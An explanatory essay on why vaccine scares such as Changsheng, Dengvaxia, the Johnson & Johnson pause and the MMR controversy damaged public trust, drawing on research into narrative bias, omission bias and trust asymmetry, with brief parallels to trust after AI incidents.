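In November 2017 Chinese regulators found that some doses of DTP, the combined whooping cough vaccine, were too weak. Changsheng Biotechnology had made 252,600 of the substandard doses and the Wuhan Institute of Biological Products 400,250. The public outcry came in July 2018, after the authorities accused Changsheng of falsifying production records for its rabies vaccine. Officials recorded no injuries from either product. The danger was that people who had received a useless dose would think they were protected.

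Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Vaccine confidence in China after the Changsheng vaccine incident*, surveyed 1,115 adults online that September. Only 30% had confidence in China's vaccines, and 55% were dissatisfied with the government's response. Both figures sound worse than they are because Liu and colleagues counted people who chose the midpoint of the confidence scale as not confident, and separated satisfied from dissatisfied people at the median score, which puts about half of any sample in each group. Local doctors recruited the respondents through chat groups. The results show that many people were uneasy after the scandal, but there was no earlier survey to compare them with, so we can't tell how much the scandal reduced confidence.

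In the survey, people who were satisfied with the government's response were more likely to have confidence in vaccines, even after Liu and colleagues allowed for age, education and worries about safety. A good response may have protected confidence, or people who already trusted the authorities may have approved of both the response and vaccines.

### Rare clots after COVID-19 vaccines, 2021

In the spring of 2021, doctors linked the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccines to a rare and dangerous form of blood clotting. On 13 April, American health agencies recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. NPR Illinois' *Can't Help Falling In Love With A Vaccine* reports that they had found six cases, one of them fatal, among 6.8 million doses. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and told doctors which symptoms to look for.

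Two early polls differed on how the pause in use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine affected public confidence. Mukherjee (2021), in *Public confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine has dropped*, reports that the share of YouGov respondents who thought this vaccine safe fell from more than half before the pause to 37% the day after the announcement. The White House preferred a poll by Echelon Insights, in which the pause seemed to have raised confidence in COVID-19 vaccines. YouGov asked about the affected brand and Echelon about the vaccines generally, so people may have concluded both that this vaccine was doubtful and that the system for catching doubtful vaccines worked. YouGov interviewed fewer people after the pause began than before it, and both polls covered only the first few days.

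Neither poll counted vaccinations. A drop in daily vaccinations after 13 April would not by itself prove that the pause had put people off, because vaccination might have slowed anyway. By about the end of the month, 44% of Americans had received a dose. The historian David Oshinsky told NPR that those people were the "low-hanging fruit" and that the hesitant would take more persuading. A study of the pause therefore has to estimate how fast vaccination would have slowed without it.

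Many countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine over the risk of blood clots, at least for younger adults. Isaacs (2021), in *Vaccine rollouts have always had doubters*, suggested that this was out of proportion to the risk and may have alarmed the public. But Isaacs acknowledged that where almost no COVID-19 was circulating, as in Australia at times, people were slightly more likely to die from a clot caused by the vaccine than from the disease. Experiments on openness about side effects can test more directly whether disclosing a risk reduces trust.

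### What separates Cutter from Dengvaxia?

The size of the harm doesn't explain the difference. Cutter's vaccine was far more dangerous to the average recipient than Johnson & Johnson's, and Dengvaxia reduced severe disease overall.

Isaacs's explanation is that people will tolerate a risky vaccine while they fear the disease more. Polio disabled an average of 35,000 Americans a year in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and frightened parents kept their children away from cinemas and swimming pools. But dengue was also a serious threat in the Philippines, where Flasche and colleagues cite 561 deaths in the first seven months of 2019. Filipino parents may still have feared dengue less than American parents feared polio. COVID-19 had killed about 573,000 Americans by the spring of 2021, and trust in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine still fell, although anyone who feared the disease could choose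 another brand. In the Chinese survey, the 88% of respondents who thought an ineffective rabies vaccine was a serious matter were slightly less likely than the rest to have confidence in vaccines, perhaps because an ineffective vaccine is more alarming when people dread the disease.

Speed is a more promising explanation if it means how soon someone found the fault. Philippine officials suspended Dengvaxia within weeks of Sanofi's announcement, but the programme had already been running for 20 months. Cutter's vaccine had been in use for about two weeks when the fault was found. The Changsheng case also fits, since about eight months passed between the failed DTP tests and the public outcry. The Johnson & Johnson pause fits only in part, because a quick response did not save the brand.

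Americans may have gone back to vaccination because the fault lay with one company and they could use vaccine from the others. At the time, though, it was less clear that only one company was at fault than it is in later retellings. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that vaccine from a second company, Wyeth, caused 37 cases of polio and that the report on them stayed confidential. Langmuir and colleagues did, however, tell a public health conference in November 1955 of their "strong suspicion" about one Wyeth batch. NORC also found that only 6% of Americans blamed Cutter for the difficulties and delay in distributing the vaccine, while 12% blamed some unidentified "they". Dengvaxia also came from a single company, yet Filipinos lost confidence in vaccines generally. They had no sound alternative to Dengvaxia, because the fault was in the vaccine's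 design and affected every dose.

Heidi Larson, who led the Philippine survey, emphasized politics in her explanation to VOA. The government that introduced Dengvaxia had lost power in 2016, and Larson thought the announcement gave its opponents a chance to attack it. Some officials claimed that corruption had led to the vaccine's adoption and that the vaccine had killed children. The Public Attorney's office investigated one child's death through a televised autopsy. Reñosa and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on vaccination policy, mostly doctors, and heard that health department staff who knew the programme often could not speak in public because of legal investigations.

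Larson contrasted this uproar with the calm in most other countries, which simply changed their guidelines and labels. But according to Flasche and colleagues, only the Philippines and Brazil had used Dengvaxia in public programmes, so most governments were responsible for few vaccinated children. This weakens the comparison, and Brazil would be a fairer one.

The subject was less politically heated in the United States in 1955, though politics was not absent. Many people told NORC's interviewers that "politics" had caused the delays, but Democrats were no more likely than Republicans to blame the Republican government. The New York Times stories examined in *More complicated than I thought, part 3* played down the danger. Two cases fit this explanation poorly. In China, confidence seems to have been low without any contest between parties. In the Johnson & Johnson case, general confidence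 apparently held up even though COVID-19 vaccination was already a partisan issue in the United States.

Four cases cannot settle which of these explanations is right. They differ in country, decade, disease and method of measuring trust, and with so few it is easy to find an explanation afterwards that fits them all. One plausible explanation, also formed with the outcomes already known, is that trust depended on whether people could see that the danger had ended. Most children infected by Cutter's vaccine fell ill within two weeks of the injection, so by July parents could see that the new batches were not causing an outbreak. In the Dengvaxia trials, the extra risk appeared only about two years after the first dose, and hundreds of thousands of Philippine families spent years not knowing whether their child was among the 15% in danger.

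### Real harm and false alarm compared

Whether a vaccine really caused harm does not reliably predict how far trust falls. In Denmark, HPV vaccination fell by about half over symptoms that researchers never traced to the vaccine. American parents had much better reason to refuse the polio vaccine in 1955, when some batches gave children polio, but most did not refuse it.

A real fault gives officials something to repair. In May 1955 the government could tell parents that it had changed the safety tests, and parents could then see the results. When a vaccine is sound, as MMR was, officials can only repeat that nothing is wrong. Some AI failures can also be repaired. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update and went back to the earlier version. A weakness shared by every current model would be more like the fault in Dengvaxia, because developers would have no sound version to go back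 to.

The distrust may also be correct. A parent who refused the polio vaccine in early May 1955 because they doubted the government's safety tests had reached much the same judgment as the Public Health Service did that summer. Regaining that parent's trust before the tests changed would not have made the vaccine any more trustworthy.

Real failures also produce false alarms. Filipinos widely blamed Dengvaxia when vaccinated children were hospitalised with dengue or died of it. Flasche and colleagues estimated that the vaccine would cause only about 13% of dengue hospitalisations among vaccinated children over five years, and that few of the cases it caused would occur in the first two and a half years. In China, people spread rumours that Changsheng's weak vaccines were toxic. After a confirmed AI failure, the public may likewise blame the system for harms it did not cause. The developer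 will struggle to show otherwise unless someone has measured how often those harms occur without the system.

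## Why can one story outweigh a large body of safety data?

One story can outweigh a large body of safety data because people act on how risky a vaccine feels, and in experiments personal accounts influence that feeling more than published rates do. Some people also mind a death caused by a vaccine more than one the vaccine would have prevented. Bad news usually lowers trust more than good news raises it. A strong reaction can still be reasonable when little data supports a safety claim, or when the event reveals that someone hid a danger.

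### How chance supplies the stories

A large vaccination programme will produce alarming stories even if the vaccine is harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country vaccinates 600,000 children in a year and one in 100 has a particular developmental condition. Suppose also that the first signs are equally likely to appear in any month of a 24-month period around the usual age for the injection. Then 6,000 of the children have the condition, and about 250 of them (6,000 divided by 24) will by chance show the first signs in the month after the injection.

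That is about five families a week, all of whom can truthfully say that their child seemed well before the injection and changed soon afterwards. Wakefield's 1998 paper described eight children whose parents blamed MMR, about 3% of the number expected by chance each year in this example. An epidemiologist would compare the 250 cases with the background rate, but a parent who sees one of these families on television can't make that comparison, because the families of the other 599,750 children have no such story to tell.

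### Personal stories and statistics

The psychologist Cornelia Betsch has run several experiments that compare the effects of such stories and statistics. In *The Influence of Narrative v. Statistical Information on Perceiving Vaccination Risks* (2011), Betsch, Ulshöfer and colleagues gave participants a figure for how often a vaccine led to adverse events and showed them an online bulletin board with ten personal accounts of vaccination.

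In the first experiment, one, two or four of the ten accounts reported an adverse event. The more of these reports participants read, the riskier they thought the vaccine was and the less they intended to have it. In the second experiment, the stated risk was 20% or 40%, and two or four of the ten accounts reported an adverse event. Doubling the number of adverse reports had more influence than doubling the stated risk. Emotional accounts raised the perceived risk more than unemotional ones did.

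Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015) found in *The narrative bias revisited* that the result depends on how researchers ask about risk. They told 277 German students about an invented disease and a vaccine against it. The stated chance of an adverse event was 5% or 40%, and one or eight of 20 accounts reported such an event. Some students first judged how likely an adverse event was, while others first marked how risky the vaccination was on a line from "not risky at all" to "very risky".

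The table gives the strength of each influence as a standardised coefficient, where 0 means no effect and larger numbers mean stronger effects.

| What students judged | Effect of the statistic | Effect of the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an adverse event, as a percentage | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Chance of an adverse event, in words | 0.56 | 0.16 (not statistically significant) |
| How risky the vaccination was | 0.29 | 0.43 |
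| How risky it was, after first judging the chance | 0.51 | 0.16 |

About 96% of the students could still repeat the stated percentage, so few had missed or forgotten it. They used it when asked for a probability but gave it less weight when asked about risk. In a second experiment, with 464 people recruited online, those who perceived more risk tended to have weaker intentions to get vaccinated (a correlation of −0.41), while percentage estimates were almost unrelated to intentions (0.01).

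The second experiment also found that participants did not simply count bad stories. Four bad accounts out of ten had the same effect as eight out of 20, so participants seem to have treated the accounts as a sample and estimated a rate from it. This is sensible when the sample is fair, but news coverage is not a fair sample. During the Danish HPV scare, girls who felt fine after the injection were not newsworthy. If people outside the laboratory also infer a rate from the accounts they hear, a single story will have the most influence on someone who has heard no others.

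Several simpler explanations failed. When participants could choose whether to read the stories, 78% did, and the stories affected them about as much as they affected participants who had to read them. The effect therefore did not depend on participants assuming that the stories mattered because the researchers made them read them. It also made no difference whether the statistic came before or after the stories. Doubts about the source did not reduce the effect much. In *Source credibility and the biasing effect of narrative information*, Haase, Betsch and Renkewitz (2015) found that stories raised perceived risk among their 265 participants regardless of cues about the source's credibility. A story does not have to be moving to have an effect. In an experiment reported in *Effect of narrative reports about vaccine adverse events and bias-awareness disclaimers*, Betsch, Renkewitz and Haase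 (2013) found that accounts stating only that an adverse event had occurred biased judgments.

These results are consistent, but most come from one group of researchers, and no participant was deciding about a real injection. The stated risks of 5% to 40% were also far higher than the risk of serious harm from a routine vaccine. People may treat a one-in-a-million risk differently, perhaps ignoring it until they hear of a case.

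### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

The stories in a vaccine scare are about harm from vaccinating, while the harm from not vaccinating usually goes unmentioned until an epidemic begins. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) tested whether people weigh these harms equally. They asked a small group to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but might kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

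A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept up to nine deaths in 10,000. Participants accepted about 5.5 on average, and about the same number when deciding whether to support a law requiring vaccination. Ritov and Baron attributed the gap to omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action. They regard this as a mistake, since every child would be safer with the vaccine.

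They also tried a version in which the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so some vaccinated children would still die of flu. The average rose to 7.1 deaths in 10,000. This is the study's best evidence for omission bias, because only the cause of the deaths had changed. But 7.1 is still well below nine, so some of the reluctance probably had another source.

One such source was missing information. In another version, 100 of every 10,000 children were susceptible to the vaccine's side effects, and no test could identify them. The overall risk was the same, but the average fell to about 4.4. It fell to 3.2 when participants learned that the susceptible children had too much of a certain chemical in their bodies. In a repeat with 30 people, 18 became less willing to vaccinate after hearing about a susceptible group, and three became more willing. Parents in the Philippines faced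 a real version of this problem with Dengvaxia.

Ritov and Baron based their problem on the whooping cough vaccine, using an early estimate of the risk of lasting brain injury that later studies did not support. Parents in the 1970s therefore had even more reason to vaccinate than the participants did.

The share of people who have the bias is uncertain. Ritov and Baron wrote that most participants in such studies do not show it, but that a substantial minority is enough to hold back a vaccination programme. But in one follow-up, only six of 22 people answered nine or ten to both versions of the question, so reluctance may be more common than Ritov and Baron suggested.

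The general finding has held up better than its application to vaccines. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, a record of replication attempts, lists a successful one from 2020, in which 313 participants judged harm through action to be more immoral than harm through inaction. That experiment repeated a 1991 study of moral judgments, though, and did not involve vaccines.

For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues sent 200 questionnaires to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. They concluded that omission bias affected parents' actual choices, but the magazine's readers may not be typical parents. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003), disputed whether reluctance to vaccinate involved an omission or a bias at all. Jiménez, Tehrani and Mesoudi,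 in *No Evidence that Omission and Confirmation Biases Affect the Perception and Recall*, found no evidence of the bias in how people perceive and remember information about vaccines.

Omission bias probably makes some parents more cautious, but this evidence cannot show how much of the fall in vaccination during any scare it explains. If the bias applies to AI, people will mind a death caused by a driverless car more than a death that a driverless car would have prevented.

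### Bad news and good news

Safety data are good news, and good news seems to do little for trust. Slovic's research on nuclear power in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) found that negative events affected people's reported trust much more than positive ones did. Psychologists call the idea that trust is easier to destroy than to create the asymmetry principle. Slovic argued that events that destroy trust are more visible than those that build it, get more coverage and usually seem more credible.

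Other researchers have found the same pattern but disagree about its cause. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that bad news had more effect than good news. But most of the British public already opposed such food, and people with firm views interpreted each event to fit them. Opponents took bad news seriously and discounted good news, which would make bad news more influential on average even if people had no general tendency to give it more weight. However, bad news also had more effect on people with no firm view either way, which existing opinions cannot explain.

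*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) likewise reports, from two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, that both the type of news and people's earlier trust made a difference. In *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, Conchie and Burns (2008) found results consistent with the asymmetry principle among 393 student nurses when the subject was risks at work. In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) suspected that part of the effect comes from comparing safety policies, which are vague, with accidents, which are specific. They therefore predicted a weaker asymmetry for news about policies.

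Distrust may not outweigh trust when people deal with machines. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes experimental games in which distrust outweighed trust between human players. When people played against an algorithm, their trust did not fall even if the algorithm kept all their money. But losing money in a game is very different from an AI accident, and people may direct their distrust at the company behind the AI instead.

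Giving bad news more weight can also be good reasoning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company has an accident in 1% of months and a careless one in 5%. Someone living near a chemical plant doesn't know which kind of company runs it. An accident is five times as likely if the company is careless, so it is strong evidence of carelessness. A month without an accident is 99% likely if the company is careful and 95% likely if it is careless, so it favors the careful company by a factor of only about 1.04. It would take about 39 months without an accident to cancel out one accident. On these numbers, a resident whose trust took three years to recover would not be irrational.

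### The social amplification of risk

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed a framework for explaining why one event becomes a national alarm and a similar one does not. Experiments on individuals cannot answer that question. The framework's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The researchers thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power.

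In the framework, an event sends out signals about a risk. Scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends, among others, strengthen or weaken those signals as they pass them on. Kasperson and colleagues called these people and organisations amplification stations. Four features of the information can strengthen the alarm: how much of it there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises.

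People then interpret the information using mental shortcuts, their own values and the views of their social group. They also consider what the event implies about future danger, and may avoid a product or place because of its bad image. Their behaviour has consequences, such as lost sales or new regulation, which can cause more alarm.

The Danish HPV scare fits this description, since newspapers, a documentary and a senior politician all passed on the alarm. Signals can also weaken. Kasperson and colleagues cited smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as serious dangers that drew little public interest.

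Amplification can cause physical harm, too. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a review of work since 2003, describes how Heidi Larson and colleagues applied the framework to vaccine hesitancy. When people refuse a vaccine because they fear it, the disease spreads and the danger to everyone increases, as happened with whooping cough in Britain.

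Some of the more than 50 articles in the review test particular links in the chain. In one experiment, messages about a risk became shorter and less accurate as they passed through ten people in turn. A study of vaccination decisions found that stories shared among friends had the largest effect on behaviour. A modelling study found that misinformation grows when health agencies stay off social media, as Ireland's health service did during its HPV scare.

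Critics say nobody can test the framework as a whole because it only sorts events after they happen. The review concedes that the framework is "not a predictive theory of social outcomes" but defends it as a way to organise evidence and suggest hypotheses.

The HPV scares show why the criticism matters. In hindsight, researchers can use the framework to describe Danish journalists as amplifying the alarm around the television documentary, and American journalists as weakening it around a similar talk show. They could not have used it to predict either outcome, and they cannot use it to forecast which AI incident will become a scandal.

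### When is a strong reaction a mistake?

How much one event should change someone's mind depends on how much they knew before. Suppose a vaccine has caused 10 known harms in 10 million doses, or 1.0 per million. One more harm raises the estimate to 1.1 per million. A newer product with one known harm in one million uses has the same estimated rate, but one more harm doubles it to 2.0 per million.

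More generally, if a product has had *n* million uses, one more harm adds 1/*n* per million to the estimated rate, assuming no further uses in the meantime. With only 10,000 uses and no known harm, the first harm would raise the estimate from zero to 100 per million.

A strong reaction to one event is therefore a mistake only when a lot of data supports the claim of safety. A parent who refused MMR in 2020 because of one child's story made that mistake, because large studies had already found no link with autism. A British parent who worried about the whooping cough vaccine in 1974 had a better case, because the large studies came later. A strong reaction to an AI accident is likewise easier to defend, because most AI safety claims have less evidence behind them.

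The data must also come from the product in use. Years of safe injections with properly made polio vaccine would not have been evidence that Cutter's faulty batches were safe.

Critics of this view of the public argue that people respond to what an event reveals about an institution as well as to the rate of harm. Kasperson and colleagues called this information the event's signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people think they understand trains, but a small nuclear reactor accident may cause a great deal if it suggests that the operators do not understand or control the danger. When regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience, the public may conclude that managers are concealing risks.

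Concealment also changes the estimated risk. If the manufacturer of the vaccine with 10 known harms in 10 million doses turns out to have recorded only one in every five harms, the best estimate rises from 1.0 to 5.0 per million, although nobody has suffered a new injury. A larger number of doses would not correct the error, because the same concealment would affect the whole record. It is therefore reasonable to stop believing the statistics after a cover-up.

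Quoting the statistics may even make matters worse. Kasperson and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that when regulators call a contaminant's risk very low compared with other risks, people may take this to mean that the regulators do not care who gets hurt. Slovic rejected the idea that public ignorance or irrationality causes conflicts over risk. Poortinga and Pidgeon's British survey on genetically modified food gives this view some support. They found that trust in regulation depended particularly on labelling, public consultation, a test to detect modified ingredients and making companies liable for damage. All four give the public some means of checking or controlling what companies do.

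The objection fits the Changsheng scandal well, because the company had falsified records and officials knew of no injuries. It fits the MMR and Danish HPV scares less well, since those began with sick children rather than a proven cover-up. It also cannot explain the bulletin-board experiments, in which stories changed how much risk people perceived even though no institution had hidden anything.

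People evidently react both to vivid cases and to signs of bad faith, and researchers can't tell the two reactions apart from a poll that shows trust falling after an accident. The difference matters for rebuilding trust, because clearer statistics might reassure someone who has overestimated a risk but will do little for someone who believes their source hid the harm. Asking students to think about probability first did reduce the influence of stories. Researchers would have to compare incidents that caused similar harm but differed in whether anyone concealed it to separate the two reactions.

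## Did the scares create distrust or release distrust that was already there?

The scares both created distrust and released existing distrust, in proportions that differ from place to place. In Pakistan, vaccination fell after a newspaper exposed a CIA vaccination drive as a cover for spying, but it fell mainly in districts that already supported Islamist parties. In Central Africa, researchers have traced distrust of medicine to events that ended in 1956, with no recent scare to explain it. The English MMR scare is harder to explain as a release of existing distrust, because better-educated parents reacted most, and they had previously vaccinated more than other parents.

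### Telling the two accounts apart

On one account, the scare causes the distrust. Parents trust a vaccine, hear that it has hurt a child and stop trusting it. On the other, parents already distrust doctors, drug companies or the government, and the scare gives them an occasion to act on it. If the second account is right, clearing up what happened will not restore trust.

Both accounts predict that trust will fall after a scare, so national polls taken before and after one can't show which is right. If the scare alone created the distrust, people who heard the same news should lose about the same amount of trust, whatever they thought before. If it released distrust that was already there, the fall should be concentrated among people with an older grievance, and that grievance should have some effect on trust even without a recent scare.

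Testing whether a scare created distrust or released it requires data on people's views or experiences from before the scare. Studies of AI incidents need the same kind of data, especially when they measure trust in AI developers, whom many people already distrusted.

### Pakistan after the CIA's vaccination ruse

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and wanted DNA from the children there to confirm it. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers to give hepatitis B vaccinations in the city. The workers did not know the real purpose. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse on 11 July. The Pakistani Taliban then accused health workers of spying for the CIA and called polio vaccination a plot to sterilise Muslims.

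*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) measured the effect with a difference-in-differences design. It calculated the difference between children born before and after the disclosure, then compared that difference across districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. This method removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole country equally. The main Islamist coalition won only 3% of the vote in 2008, but more than 20% in some districts.

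Vaccination rates in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support fell by 23% to 39% relative to districts at the 10th percentile. These are proportional declines, so a 30% fall would take coverage from 60% to 42%. Rates stayed stable in areas with low Islamist support. Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with 0.8 more polio cases per district, enough to double the average.

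Administrative records show that vaccination drives were about as intense in hostile districts as elsewhere, which suggests that vaccinators did not avoid those districts. Parents also became less likely to take a sick child to a formal doctor, and more likely to use informal doctors and traditional birth attendants. Vaccination fell further for girls than for boys, as one would expect if some parents believed a rumour that the polio vaccine would sterilise Muslim girls.

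Both explanations are needed here. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found no sign that the districts were already diverging before July 2011, so the disclosure or the propaganda that followed must have mattered, though the two came too close together for the study to separate their effects. But the same national news had little effect where the Taliban had few sympathisers.

Supporting an Islamist party is also different from distrusting vaccines, and many of these parents had been vaccinating their children until then. They did, however, already have some trust in the people who would later attack vaccination. The fall in vaccination was concentrated in districts where many people neither used nor trusted mainstream media and relied more on religious leaders and word of mouth.

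### Colonial medicine in Central Africa

Between 1921 and 1956, French colonial governments sent medical teams through Central Africa to treat and prevent sleeping sickness, a lethal disease spread by tsetse flies. The teams forcibly examined millions of villagers and injected them with drugs of doubtful value that could cause blindness, gangrene and death. This was many villagers' first contact with modern medicine.

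Lowes and Montero (2021), in *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, digitised three decades of military archives to count the years in which colonial medical teams visited each area of what are now Cameroon, Chad, Gabon, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo. They compared these counts with recent health surveys, which record how many of nine standard vaccinations each young child has had. The surveys also offer adults a free blood test for anaemia or HIV, and Lowes and Montero treated refusal as a sign of distrust in medicine.

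The average area had 15 years of visits. That much exposure was associated with a vaccination score 5.8 percentage points lower and a blood test refusal rate 5.4 percentage points higher. The average child had received about half of the nine vaccinations.

The teams might have gone more often to places that were already less trusting. To rule this out, Lowes and Montero needed a factor that drew the teams to an area but had no connection with trust. They used how well the soil suited cassava compared with millet, the traditional crop. People who grow cassava have to soak it in water, which exposes them to tsetse flies, and colonial officials had noticed that sleeping sickness and cassava went together. Areas better suited to cassava therefore drew more visits. When Lowes and Montero used only the differences in visits predicted by the soil, the estimated effects of 15 years of visits rose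 to 12.5 points on vaccination and 8.2 on refusals.

Soil could also affect vaccination in other ways, such as through farm incomes. Cameroon offers a way to test this, because Britain ruled part of it and ran no such campaigns there. Within 50 kilometres of the old border between the British and French parts, the soil measure predicted vaccination and refusals on the French side but not on the British side.

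The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Only 4.8% of people refused the blood tests, so an effect of 5.4 points or more for an average area, taken literally, would imply a refusal rate below zero without the campaigns.

Surveys from Cameroon and Gabon show that people in heavily visited areas trusted their neighbours, the police and local government as much as people elsewhere did. They reported similar access to clinics but used them less. World Bank health projects also did worse in these areas, but the Bank's other projects did not. The distrust was specific to medicine. Families seem to have handed it down, because the history of a person's own ethnic group predicted refusal even after allowing for the history of the groups living nearby.

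This strongly supports the second account. Some of these villagers would have an old and well-founded reason to believe a rumour about a new vaccine.

### The Tuskegee study and the dispute over it

From 1932 to 1972 the United States Public Health Service studied hundreds of poor Black men in the area around Tuskegee, Alabama, most of whom had syphilis. Its doctors let the men believe they were getting treatment and withheld penicillin, which had become the standard cure by the mid-1940s. The Associated Press exposed the study in 1972, and health writers have often cited it since to explain why Black Americans distrust medicine.

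In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) studied how the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee syphilis study affected people aged 45 to 74. They expected it to affect those who most resembled the victims, so they combined three comparisons: Black men with white men or Black women, before 1972 with after, and people living near Tuskegee with those farther away. After the disclosure, for each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, Black men made about 1.3 fewer doctor visits a year relative to white men and about one fewer relative to Black women, a drop of 20% to 30%. They estimated that the disclosure shortened the life expectancy of 45-year-old Black men by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the gap with white men in 1980.

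They checked whether other groups showed the same pattern. White men did not relative to white women, nor did Black women relative to white women. They also repeated the analysis around other places in the country, and the effect was larger around Tuskegee than around 92% to 98% of them.

The physician and columnist Aaron Carroll was impressed by Alsan and Wanamaker's study but not convinced. In *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (The Incidental Economist, 2016), he found it hard to believe that Black men had not shared their fears with Black women, who showed no such effect. The area around Tuskegee also includes most of the Deep South, where hospitals may have been turning Black men away. Alsan and Wanamaker replied that they had never put the full blame on one event.

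In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, Kaestner (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the original methods were faulty and that there was no credible evidence of an effect on mortality.

Alsan and Wanamaker's survey data on trust in doctors come from 1998, 26 years after the disclosure. They show more distrust among Black men nearer Tuskegee, but they can't show that it began in 1972. Two historians who spoke to Carroll doubted that people were reacting to the Tuskegee study itself. Susan Reverby called it a metaphor for structural racism, and Alice Dreger said that African Americans who distrust health care "see plenty of reasons all around them to do so".

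An experiment that Lowes and Montero cite gives some support to Dreger's view. Black men were more likely to accept a flu vaccine and blood tests when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor. If the doctor's race can change the decision, the distrust is not simply fixed by past events. The disclosure may well have done harm, but this study is too contested to show how much.

### The MMR claim in Britain and the United States

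Wakefield's claim about MMR reached both Britain and the United States, rich countries with similar medicine, but only Britain had a large fall in vaccination. *Could it happen here?* (2005) describes a dramatic effect in Britain and "virtually none" in the United States.

The MMR scare had a small effect in the United States. In *Media coverage of the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism controversy*, Smith, Ellenberg and colleagues (2008) measured the share of children who had received every standard vaccine except MMR, a sign that someone had singled it out. The share rose from 0.77% to 2.1% in the 2000 survey, then returned to its earlier level before sustained news coverage began. It was higher in private practices and unrelated to family characteristics, so some of the hesitation may have come from doctors who had read the research.

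One explanation for the difference is that some people in Britain already distrusted officials because of the mad cow crisis. Officials had played down the danger of infected beef during that crisis, which peaked two years before Wakefield's press conference. Heidi Larson told PBS's *Two Countries, One Deadly Disease* that this had left people distrusting public health officials. Open University teaching material suggests that the handling of the crisis made some parents more likely to suspect a cover-up over MMR. The government's refusal to offer single vaccines then seemed to confirm that suspicion, though officials reasonably feared that children would miss some of the six injections.

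But Britain and the United States had already diverged in the same way in the 1970s and 1980s, before anyone knew of mad cow disease. Whooping cough vaccination collapsed in Britain but held up among American schoolchildren. American laws requiring vaccination for school entry could explain the difference both times. Saad Omer, a vaccine researcher, told PBS that such laws make vaccinating more convenient than not vaccinating.

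The laws don't fully explain the difference either. The American survey covered children under three, most of whom were years from starting school, so their parents could have put off MMR as British parents did, although day-care rules would have stopped some of them. Timing may have mattered too. Wakefield did not appear in the American media until 2000. By then, several studies had found no link between MMR and autism, and many worried American parents were more concerned about thimerosal, a preservative in other vaccines.

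The comparison shows that the same allegation can have very different effects on vaccination, so the content of an allegation is a poor guide to the damage it will do. It can't show that the mad cow crisis made British parents more likely to refuse vaccination, because it covers only two countries and they differ in at least three ways.

### Which British parents reacted most

Differences within Britain are more informative, because every parent there had lived through the mad cow crisis and none faced a school vaccination law. *Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth, 2008) combined vaccination records from 95 English health areas with survey data on their residents. Between 1998 and 2003, MMR uptake fell by about ten percentage points more among parents who had stayed in education past 18 than among other parents. The more educated parents had been more likely than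 others to vaccinate before the scare, but were less likely to by its height.

Most of this gap opened early, when there was little press coverage. BBC News Online ran 15 articles on the controversy in 1998 and 1999 combined, and 20 in one quarter of 2001. Since most of the national decline came after 2000, less educated parents probably accounted for much of that later decline.

Area-level figures can mislead, because the parents who refused MMR in an educated area may not be the educated ones. Anderberg and colleagues therefore also used a survey of individual families with children born from September 2000. They again found that more educated parents were less likely to accept MMR.

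The simplest reading is that educated parents heard of the claim sooner and acted on it, which supports the first account. Older suspicion of official advice may also have played a part, but the data don't measure it. Many of these parents had not turned against vaccination in general. In the published version of the study, Anderberg and colleagues found evidence that wealthier parents paid for single vaccines privately, so they rejected the government's assurance about one product but still protected their children from measles. Yet uptake of vaccines not implicated in the scare also declined in the more educated areas relative to other areas, which is hard to explain as a response to information about MMR.

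The pattern in England is nearly the reverse of the one near Tuskegee, Alabama, where Alsan and Wanamaker found the largest effects among Black men with less education and income. Those men resembled the victims. The English parents who reacted first were probably those who followed medical news, so no single type of person reacts to every scare.

### Access, cost and complacency

Many children miss vaccinations for reasons other than distrust. In the five countries that Lowes and Montero studied, the average child lacked about half of the nine vaccinations. The colonial campaigns account for 5.8 to 12.5 percentage points of that shortfall, or roughly an eighth to a quarter. Distrust from other grievances may explain some of the rest, but distance, poverty and unreliable supply probably explain much of it.

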